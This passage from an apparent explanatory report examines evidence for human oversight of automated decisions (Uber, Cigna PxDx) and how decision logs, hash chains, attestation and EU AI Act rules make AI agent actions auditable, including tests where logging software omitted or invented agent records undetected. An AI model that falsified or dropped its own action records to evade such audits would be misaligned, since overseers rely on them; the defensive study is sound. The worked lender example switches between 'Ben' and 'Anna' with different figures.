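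The Allegheny studies are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Green's claim, because the call workers did catch wrong scores. But unlike many reviewers, they had information from the call itself, which gave them grounds for their own view. Allegheny therefore shows that oversight can work, while policies that require a human check in every agency are based on the stronger assumption that it generally does.

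Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and to submit that evidence to public review. The tests above could supply such evidence, but a list of names and approval times could not.

### Uber's account deactivations

The outcome of a dispute between Uber and four of its drivers depended on evidence of human review. Uber had permanently deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. EU data protection law restricts such automated decisions when they seriously affect a person.

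Uber replied that its software only detected signs of fraud, that a specialist team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided otherwise for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary says Uber had not demonstrated that the manual checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

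The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before deactivating the account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The district court was satisfied with Uber's procedure, but the appeal court, which heard much the same account of it, wanted to know what employees had done in each driver's case. Uber had described how reviews were supposed to work but had not produced records showing how each decision was made. For each driver, it could have shown which trips the two employees examined, what innocent explanations they considered, and when each of them reached a decision. It would also have helped to show a few cases in which the team had cleared a driver whom the software had flagged. An override rate is poor evidence of good review, but even a few documented overrides can refute the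 claim that reviewers always agree with the software.

A record that two people reviewed a case is also less reassuring if they worked together. If the second employee could see that the first had already confirmed the fraud, they may have signed off without forming their own opinion. For remote biometric identification, EU law generally requires two people to verify a match separately, and a log can show that they did so only if it records what the second person could see.

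The finding also affected the drivers' right to information about the system's logic. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the court limited that right to fully automated decisions. On that reading, a company that proves a person really reviewed the case also escapes the duty to explain the algorithm. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the broader interpretation that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020.

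According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber in October 2023 for not fully complying with the Dutch ruling. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, between 2018 and 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the investigation, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

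Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that only a small number of drivers were affected, and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). For 126 drivers, a list of the reviewer, time and reason for each permanent deactivation would fit on a few pages. If such records exist, they should mostly settle who is right about that year.

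### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each diagnosis. Claims that do not match go to a *medical director*, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, for a decision to deny payment.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said of signing denials in batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees said that the doctors did this without opening patient files.

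Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the claim that its doctors denied claims without examining them. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), from the lawsuit that followed, sets out both sides' positions. In it, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of covered services. It also says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

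Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards with the number of PxDx cases each had handled. According to ProPublica, one director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If the director had spent eight hours reviewing claims on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, each claim would have received just under ten seconds. So if the scorecard counts individual denials, as former Cigna doctors said it does, the director's average review was very short even if the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds is wrong.

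A short review is easier to defend if the doctor only has to confirm that a diagnosis code is missing from a list, which may take no more than a few seconds. But then the list determines the decision, and it is hard to see what medical judgement the doctor adds. Two former doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Cigna gives a different account of what its directors looked at. A saved copy of the screen would show how much information they had.

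The number of successful appeals would not show how many denials were wrong. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Most of the tests cost a few hundred dollars, and many patients might pay that to avoid the trouble of appealing. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 claim for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case shows that a second review inside the same company can repeat a mistake, but not how many other denials were wrong.

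Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors did use PxDx. The judge held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also found that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

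At that stage, the court had to accept the patients' factual allegations as true and decide whether they would amount to a violation, so it did not determine whether the doctors had in fact spent 1.2 seconds. It dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Three of the six also lost their remaining legal claims for lack of a record. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces separate letters to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients argued that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California therefore found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. The absence of a letter proves this only if Cigna sent one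 after every PxDx denial, which patients can hardly check. A log of every insurance claim that passed through PxDx, with or without a letter, would have been stronger evidence for either side.

The case is still at the evidence stage. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which both sides asked for more time. They proposed that the patients apply by 29 October 2026 for permission to represent a wider class of policyholders, and that the last brief be due in March 2027. The lawyers are sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. Cigna's system may have recorded when each director opened a batch, how many claims it contained and when the director signed it. If so, those records would probably reveal more about the reviews than most of the documents produced.

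## How the records are linked, dated and protected from alteration

Even if Cigna's system recorded when each director signed a batch of denials, a patient would still have to link the batch to her own claim and to the list of accepted treatments Cigna used that day. An investigator can combine entries from separate systems only if they share identifiers, and can rely on the result only if any later change would be detectable.

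### One decision in six stores

A lender refused Ben, the applicant with a 20% chance of default, at a threshold of 0.167 and would have approved him at 0.286. Suppose its system scored and refused him on 11 March, the lender raised the threshold on 12 March, and an employee reviewed the case on 13 March because Ben had objected. His decision record might look like this.

| Part | Entry | Kept in | Identifiers |
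|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Income, debts and payment history, received 11 March 10:02 | Application system | A-2093 |
| Model and score | Version 2.3, score 0.20, input fingerprint 7c1e | Model log | A-2093, D-4471 |
| Threshold | 0.167 | Rules log | D-4471, C-17 |
| Rule fired | Rule 1, version 8: refuse above the threshold | Rules log | D-4471, C-17 |
| Outcome | Refusal letter, 11 March 10:05 | Correspondence archive | D-4471 |
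| Review | Employee 14 upheld the refusal, 13 March 15:20, "score too high" | Case-handling system | D-4471, V-310 |
| Settings | Threshold 0.167, in force from 2 February to 12 March 09:00 | Configuration history | C-17 |

The application number, A-2093, connects Ben's data to his score. The decision number, D-4471, connects the score to the rule, the letter and the review, and C-17 identifies the settings. The review has its own number because Ben might object twice. If the model log left out A-2093, nobody could show that the score of 0.20 was Ben's.

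The input fingerprint is a hash of the data the model received. An investigator can recompute it from the stored application. If the result is not 7c1e, the stored data differ from the data the model scored, perhaps because someone has since corrected Ben's income.

Without shared identifiers, an investigator has to match entries by time. A lender with 10,000 applications in a ten-hour day receives one every 3.6 seconds on average, so a five-second difference between two clocks is enough to match one applicant's score with another's refusal. Software can avoid this by creating a shared identifier when it makes each decision. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks requests against written rules, gives each decision an identifier and returns it to the program that sent the request, which can store it with the applicant's decision letter. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision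 Logs*, each log entry also identifies the running copy of Open Policy Agent that made the decision.

A missing identifier matters most when another record is missing too. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log, the approval server and the mail gateway all show the same recipient and attachment, so the email met the policy. For another, the agent's entry has no identifier, and the firm lost that hour of the approval server's log when it moved its storage. Zhao calls that email "undecidable" because the lost log may have contained an approval. The firm failed to keep its records, but an auditor cannot conclude that it broke its approval policy.

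### What an investigator concludes about Ben

Ben complains to a regulator in September, when the threshold is still 0.286. The table compares what an investigator would conclude from the configuration history and from the current setting alone.

| Question | With the configuration history | With only the current 0.286 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the system have refused Ben on 11 March? | Yes, because 0.20 was above 0.167 | No, so the software seems to have a fault |
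| Was "score too high" a true reason on 13 March? | True of the threshold Ben was refused under, false of the one then in force | False, so the employee seems careless |
| What happened to others refused before 12 March with scores from 0.167 to 0.286? | The lender applied its rule correctly, then relaxed it | The same fault seems to have affected them all |
| Who is answerable for the refusal? | Whoever approved 0.167 and its assumed costs | Apparently the software team |

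If the investigator could see only the current setting, they would look for a software fault that never existed and fail to ask whether the lender should have offered those earlier applicants a second chance.

Whether the employee made a mistake depends on whether the lender's policy applies the threshold from the day of the decision or the day of the review, and on which threshold he saw. The configuration history is not enough to settle this. If his screen showed the old refusal next to the live threshold, he saw a score of 0.20, a limit of 0.286 and the word "refused", and should have asked why. The review entry therefore needs to record both the threshold on his screen and the one the system used.

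A lender can prevent this confusion by writing a transition rule for every change. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) contains two different rules. The removal of the 620 minimum applied only to loan files created on or after 16 November 2025. Fannie Mae also removed a separate 720 minimum for certain borrowers with seven to ten financed properties, and that change applied to any file that a lender submitted or resubmitted from that weekend. If a lender created a file for such a borrower on 10 November and resubmitted it on 20 November, a score of 700 would no longer fail the 720 minimum, but a score of 610 would still fail the 620 minimum. An investigator who knew only that both minimums ended that weekend would wrongly conclude that the 610 score passed.

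### Recording the number or a reference to it

Ben's rules log holds both the threshold and a reference to the settings it came from. Many systems store only a reference. Open Policy Agent's standard log entry, for example, includes the revision of the rules in use, but a threshold such as 0.167 would appear only if it were part of the input or the result.

A reference to the settings takes little space and lets a reader look up the rest of their details, including who approved them. But it is useless if the organisation deletes the old version, and misleading if the settings change while the label stays the same. Fannie Mae's software was called version 12.0 both before and after it dropped the minimum credit score of 620, so "12.0" in a loan file does not show whether the minimum applied. A hash of the settings would have distinguished the two versions, because it would have changed when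 the minimum was removed.

The number can be read without consulting any other store, and it can reveal that a change did not go as planned. Suppose the lender runs four servers and one of them fails to load the new settings until 14:00 on 12 March. An applicant with a score of 0.20 whose case reaches that server at noon is refused, although the configuration history gives the threshold at that time as 0.286. Only the 0.167 in the applicant's entry shows that the server was still using the old threshold. For this to work, the program must log the value it actually compared with the score, not a copy from somewhere else.

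The number adds only a few bytes to each entry, so there is little reason not to log it with the reference and the hash.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

An *append-only* store accepts new entries but does not let users change or delete old ones. Whoever administers the store may still be able to get around this, so many designs add a *hash chain*, which makes changes detectable instead of trying to prevent them. Each entry carries a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

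hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, contents of entry i).

H is usually SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. To show how the chain works, a toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits, starting from a hash of zero. The entries are Ben's score and the two thresholds, in thousandths. Later, somebody changes the threshold of 11 March from 167 to 286.

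| Entry | Original contents | Original hash | Contents after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's score | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold on 11 March | 167 | 567 | 286 | 686 |
| Threshold from 12 March | 286 | 255 | 286 | 088 |

A checker who recomputes the chain gets 686 where the log has 567. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this from the first entry onwards and reports the position of the first mismatch. (With the toy function, anyone could find different contents that give 567. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to do that.)

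An employee who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the hashes 567 and 255 with 686 and 088, and the false chain will pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a design for controlling AI agents, points out that such a rewrite is detectable only if somebody keeps the latest hash outside the system. If the lender sent 255 to an outsider on the evening of 12 March, the outsider would notice that the chain now produces 088. The outsider needs only that number and so learns nothing about Ben.

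*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to keep such a hash, including timestamping services, public logs and blockchains. It warns that if the operator controls an append-only log, others must still trust the operator. *Mandato* (2026) proposes sealing batches of entries at intervals with a trusted timestamp. If the timestamp is a qualified EU timestamp, the law presumes that the sealed data are intact, and anyone who disputes this must prove otherwise.

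A timestamp proves that data existed by a certain time. If the lender had its settings stamped on 2 February, it can show that it did not set the threshold of 0.167 after refusing Ben. If the first stamp on an entry dated 2 February is from June, an investigator has reason to suspect backdating. A lender that stamps its log only once a day can still rewrite that day's entries until the stamp is made.

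### Missing and false entries

A hash chain cannot show that the system's entries were true when it wrote them, or that it wrote every entry it should have. If a fault makes the lender's system log a threshold of 0.167 while it compares scores with 0.150, the chain will preserve the wrong number.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with software that runs AI agents and records what they do. They made one such program leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed the check in all 28. Even without interference, a widely used program, SWE-agent, in 19 of 28 runs rejected some of the actions the model requested and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections.

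Comparing a record with a second source reveals alterations much more reliably than careful reading does. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, panels of three human readers noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched records. In one test, comparing the program's own record with an independent log of the messages between the program and the model revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

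A lender could similarly compare its log with the records other organisations already keep of its activity. If the credit bureau's invoice lists 5,000 reports for loan applications and the lender's log contains only 4,990 decisions, ten applications need an explanation. The lender should also check that every logged decision has a credit report, because a decision without one may be an invented entry. Neither check would reveal a wrong threshold logged for a genuine application, so investigators still need to check the contents of some entries.

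A crash can also erase the newest entries, and the chain will still pass the check because the remaining links are intact. Shaw (2026) tested this in *No Decision Without a Record*, using a system that decides whether AI agents may carry out actions. The system saved every decision to disk before it answered, and returned an error if it could not. Across 70 runs with deliberate faults and 155,946 requests, it never returned a decision that was missing from the chain. Shaw then let the database confirm each entry before the entry was safely on disk. In five runs with crashes, the system lost seven decisions it had already sent out, and every chain still passed the check.

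Saving the record first slows the system down. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second. That is about five million a day, far more than most lenders need but perhaps too few for a large card network. Other systems allow gaps in the record so that they can keep running. For example, Open Policy Agent has an optional limit on log entries per second and drops any above it.

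Shaw's system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program waiting for them and another 4,548 that arrived after that program's two-second deadline. An entry for a decision therefore does not prove that anyone acted on it, so Ben's record needs the refusal letter as well as the rule's result.

Zhao points out that a company's claim that a person approves every email is easier to disprove than to confirm. One authenticated email with no matching entry in a complete approval log disproves it. To confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, and the company's own log cannot provide that, however well the company protects it.

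### Showing which program and settings ran

Ben's entry lists version 2.3 of the model, but the lender's own software wrote the entry. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider check such a claim with the help of the processor. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants cannot write to please the model, but applicants want proof that the agency used the criteria it had approved.

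In this design, the agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, criteria, instructions and software. When the protected environment starts, the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The report contains the hash and a fresh number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the published ones. After scoring a proposal, the environment signs a bundle that contains the report, the time, the score, and hashes of the original document and the text the model received.

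Ben's lender could use the same method to prove that it used the approved model and threshold without publishing either, but the threshold has to be among the settings the processor measures. If the program fetches it from an ordinary database after that measurement, the report will be the same whether the threshold is 0.167 or 0.286.

Bicakci makes clear that attestation cannot show that a model is accurate or that the criteria are fair. It also doesn't cover anything outside the protected environment, such as the employee's review of Ben's case. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list could approve whatever it is running.

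The hardware can fail as well. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors, using a device placed between the processor and its memory. They could also extract attestation keys, which an attacker could use to sign false reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most outside hackers lack but a lender running the model in its own building has. Attestation was supposed to remove the need to take the lender's word, so it is probably more convincing when an independent company houses the machine.

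### Replaying a decision

Rerunning Ben's case from the beginning requires the same model, the data as they stood on 11 March, and the code that prepared them. The data are easy to lose. If the model used "late payments in the past twelve months" and the lender recalculates it in September, the figure will cover a different period. Solozobov mentions this kind of gap, along with random steps in preparing the data, as a reason some machine-learning decisions are hard to reconstruct.

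The old program has to remain available too. When Fannie Mae introduced version 12.0 of its underwriting software in January 2025, lenders could still resubmit version 11.1 files to that version. They could read the findings from version 11.0 but could no longer run it, and had to create a new file to get an updated recommendation, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0* (2024). A lender could therefore see the old result for a borrower from early 2023 but could not test whether the same data would produce it again.

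Some models give different outputs for the same input. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an exact replay also needs the settings that control the randomness and the *seed*, the number the program uses to generate its random choices. Even then, the output may differ if the software libraries or the hardware have changed, because small rounding differences can change which word the model chooses. A lender that uses another company's model over the internet often cannot control these details.

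The lender can still replay every step after the model. It takes the recorded score of 0.20 as given, applies the settings of 11 March, and checks that the result is a refusal. Similarly, Open Policy Agent can save the answers it received from outside sources, such as a website, so that a later replay uses the same ones. But if an entry is too large to upload, the program drops those answers first, so it may not be able to support the replays that depend on the most outside data.

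Repeated runs can show how much a decision depended on chance. Suppose a lender runs a language model on Ben's file 100 times and 70 of the scores are above the 0.167 threshold. This shows that Ben had about a 30% chance of approval with the same data and threshold, and he might reasonably object to that. Only the original log can show what the model returned on 11 March. The lender should also log every run it made that day, because otherwise an employee could repeat the scoring until he got the result he wanted and keep only that one.

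Solozobov notes that judging whether the decision was appropriate requires more than a successful replay, such as evidence that the model was suitable for this kind of case.

### Retention, privacy and corrections

Storage is cheap for a system that handles 10,000 cases a day. At 2 kilobytes each, the decision records take up about 7 gigabytes a year. Saving a 500-kilobyte image of the screen for each of 800 daily reviews adds about 146 gigabytes, which is still affordable. Cost becomes a serious constraint when a system stores video or handles millions of payments a day.

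Solozobov's format handles high volumes by keeping full records only for high-stakes decisions and shorter ones for the rest. But the system has to choose which record to keep before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute. A blocked payment of €40 may look trivial until someone discovers that the same rule blocked 50,000 others. Even the short records should therefore contain the score and the threshold.

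Privacy is usually the better reason to keep less data. Ben's record includes his income and debts, and the longer the lender keeps these details, the greater the chance that someone will misuse or steal them. The configuration history contains almost no personal data apart from the names of the people who approved changes. The lender can therefore keep that history for decades and delete applicants' data much earlier, subject to any legal minimum retention period.

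Deleting Ben's data from an entry breaks the hash chain at that point. The usual solution is to store the data elsewhere and put only a hash of it in the chain. *aiAuthZ* uses a version of this. When the retention period ends, the system erases the entry's encrypted contents and logs the erasure. It keeps the hash and the decision, so the chain still passes the check. An investigator can then prove that the lender refused Ben on 11 March but can no longer check his score.

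A plain hash protects personal data poorly when there are few possible values. A computer can hash all of the roughly 200,000 whole-euro incomes up to €200,000 in well under a second and find the one that matches the recorded hash. Solozobov recommends recording sensitive inputs as hashes, but for a single number such as income, the lender should use a *keyed hash*, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

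The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, also includes keyed hashes among the measures in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The board strongly discourages storing readable personal data on a blockchain, because people have rights to correction and erasure, and nobody can remove an entry later without detection. Parts of the guidelines do not cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as Ben's lender might, but the board says the same measures could be useful there. It also warns that identifiers and other data left on a chain may count as personal data, so erasing Ben's income may not be enough if D-4471 can still be linked to him.

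When an organisation removes data from a record, the record should show the removal. Open Policy Agent can strip passwords and other sensitive data from an entry before sending it to the log, and it lists the fields it has erased. A reader can then tell whether somebody removed a missing income figure or the system never received it.

Corrections are easier to reconcile with a chain. Suppose Ben's income was €2,900 a month, but a clerk typed €2,100. If the lender overwrites the figure, an investigator can no longer see what the model received and may not be able to explain the refusal. Under Solozobov's format, the lender instead adds a new entry that refers to D-4471 and gives the correct income. Both figures survive, as the wrong and correct scores did in Allegheny County. The software has to show the correction whenever someone opens the original entry. Otherwise, the next employee to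 review Ben's case may refuse him again because of the €2,100.

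## What EU law and its draft standards require to be recorded

An investigator needs seven linked entries to explain why the lender refused Ben, but the law may not require the lender to keep all of them. The two most relevant EU laws are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act's duties on documentation, logs and human oversight for *high-risk* AI systems do not apply yet. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that software makes without a person.

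### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and parts of policing. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the entry on credit scoring, so a bank may have to log how it scores a loan applicant but not how it blocks a card payment. A separate rule linked to Annex I makes AI high-risk if it is in a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

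These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that the standards were available. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

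A system that is on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If a software company sells the first copy of a scoring system in November 2027, a lender that buys another copy in 2030 could probably use it without the logs that the Act requires. But somebody would have to show that the design had not changed significantly since 2 December 2027. A dated history of versions and settings is the obvious evidence, so a company has a reason to keep one even if its system is exempt.

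### Documentation and instructions for use

The table shows the main duties and what each would contribute to Anna's decision record.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it adds to Anna's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation | How the model works and how the provider tested it |
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can log relevant events automatically | Probably her score of 0.11, perhaps not the threshold |
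| Article 13 | Provider | Instructions for use | How accurate the score should be and how to read the logs |
| Article 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that people can oversee effectively | Evidence that the underwriter could override the proposal |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Logs kept for at least six months | Log entries from 12 and 13 March |
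| Article 26 | Deployer | Competent reviewers, monitoring, notice to the people affected | The underwriter's training and authority |

Several items in the European Commission's *Annex IV* could cover a decision threshold, although the annex does not use the word "threshold". The provider must describe the "main classification choices", the reasons for key design choices and any trade-offs, and must include signed and dated test reports and the system's accuracy for specific groups. A provider that sells a system with a built-in threshold could hardly describe its main classification choices without mentioning the threshold.

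The position is less clear if the provider sells only the score and the lender sets the thresholds in its own software. The provider may never learn that this lender refuses loans at 0.20. Annex IV also requires a description of relevant changes during the system's life, but only those the provider makes. So probably nobody would have had to update the technical documentation when the lender's head of credit risk raised the approval threshold from 0.10 to 0.12.

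Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for this documentation, and the 2026 amendments extend that option to somewhat larger ones. The Commission must draw up the form and so will largely decide how much these companies reveal about their thresholds.

The instructions for use are a better place to deal with thresholds that the deployer sets. Article 13 requires them to cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may affect it, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A careful provider would also state the threshold at which it measured accuracy and the range within which the deployer may change that threshold. Deployers have to follow the instructions, so an investigator could then check whether a threshold of 0.12 was within the permitted range.

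### What the log has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article sets no minimum contents for most systems, and it does not mention scores, thresholds, escalations or overrides.

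The purposes arguably imply some of these. For example, if refusals rise by a third, a lender can hardly monitor its system with a log that does not show whether applicants became less creditworthy or somebody lowered the threshold.

A provider could reply that the threshold is not part of the AI system. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. A model that estimates Anna's risk at 0.11 does this, but ordinary code that compares 0.11 with 0.10 does not. If the lender runs the comparison in separate software, the provider might consider its log complete once it contains the score. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet. Solozobov sees a similar difficulty with groups of AI agents, where each agent's log may hold only part of the decision.

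Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as police facial recognition. The log must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. A sufficient entry might read: 3 May, 14:02 to 14:05, custody database, photo 5518, verified by officers 41 and 58.

This entry contains neither the score nor the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's test showed that false matches are far more common at a threshold of 0.70 than at 0.80. If an EU police force used the same software, an investigator could not tell from the required entries which of the two thresholds had produced a match. The log also need not include photos that led to no match, so it would be little help in estimating how many wanted people the system had missed.

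The European Commission's *Article 14* states the general rule that two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires logs to name the people involved in that verification, so it is unclear whether a log must name anyone where the law has waived the rule.

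Recording who reviewed an output can also be harder than recording what the software did. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging with an open-source tool in about 32 hours of work. Staff could then trace what the system had done, but the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the person who checked the output. Adding that person's identity would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy. The Act requires logs to identify the reviewer only for remote biometric identification, but a lender with a log like this could not use it to show who refused Anna.

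Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Ben was refused on 11 March and complained to a regulator in September. A non-financial company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted his before the regulator asked for them. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law must instead keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

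Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes how a system was supposed to work, for ten years. It can therefore outlast the evidence of what the system did by more than nine years.

### Human oversight and the evidence for it

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a record of each review, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log and making oversight possible are separate duties.

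The two duties are still connected, because a company may have to prove that its oversight works. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that even a well-structured record does not fulfil the duty of oversight, but that a record nobody can interpret cannot be evidence of oversight. Suppose the only entry about Anna's review is "user 27, 10:21, status 3". This may count towards the logging duty, but it cannot show that the underwriter was able to override the system if the reader doesn't know whether status 3 means a refusal, or which proposal it answered.

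Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives more specific advice in its non-binding December 2025 guide to Article 14. It recommends that systems record both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. It also distinguishes *human in the loop*, where a person approves an action before it takes effect, from *human on the loop*, where a person can only reverse it afterwards. AESIA usually recommends human in the loop for high-risk systems, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo.

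One of its examples is a smart insulin pump that proposes each dose for a doctor to validate or adjust. The two entries might show that the system proposed eight units and the doctor approved six.

AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real error. This is safer than mixing planted cases with real ones, but reviewers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual.

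Deployers will also need evidence of how they organised the reviews. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says an organisation chart is not enough. It recommends evidence of the named reviewer and their authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Article 26 does not list these items, but a company with none of them would struggle to prove that it had assigned anyone to oversee the system.

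The Act is stricter about police searches of recorded images. Police must document each use in the case file, make that record available to the authorities on request and report on their use every year, although they may withhold sensitive operational data. They may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output. A case file that contained only the match would therefore suggest a breach, whatever the threshold was.

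### Whether a new threshold is a "substantial modification"

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's documentation and testing duties. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial *conformity assessment* (the check a system must pass before it goes on the market) and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

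A change of threshold can fall on either side of this line, as these invented cases show.

| Change by the deployer | Did the provider foresee it? | Effect | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender raises its approval threshold from 0.10 to 0.12 | Yes, it tested every threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 | Fewer applicants go to review | No |
| A police force lowers a face-matching threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 | No, it tested only 0.80 | About twelve times as many searches with false matches | Quite possibly |
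| A lender sets both of its thresholds to 0.20 | No, its oversight measures rely on underwriters | The review band disappears and software decides every case | Probably |

Some companies will object that adjusting a threshold is ordinary use. They have a point, because a lender might leave a bad threshold in place if every adjustment risked making it a provider. The definition mostly avoids this problem by exempting changes that the provider foresaw. A provider might try to cover every adjustment by declaring that customers may use any threshold, but then it should have test results for the whole range.

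If the change is substantial, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. Under the 2026 amendments, it still has to give the new provider the technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

The answer also affects older systems, which are exempt from the Act until they undergo a "significant change". According to the Act's recitals, this term means essentially the same as a substantial modification, so lowering a threshold too far in 2028 could bring a system from 2026 under the Act.

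The logs required by Article 12 are meant partly to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A log that omitted threshold changes could not identify those situations for the police force or the second lender in the table. This is probably the best argument that the Act already requires systems to log threshold changes, at least where the threshold is part of the system.

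### The two draft standards

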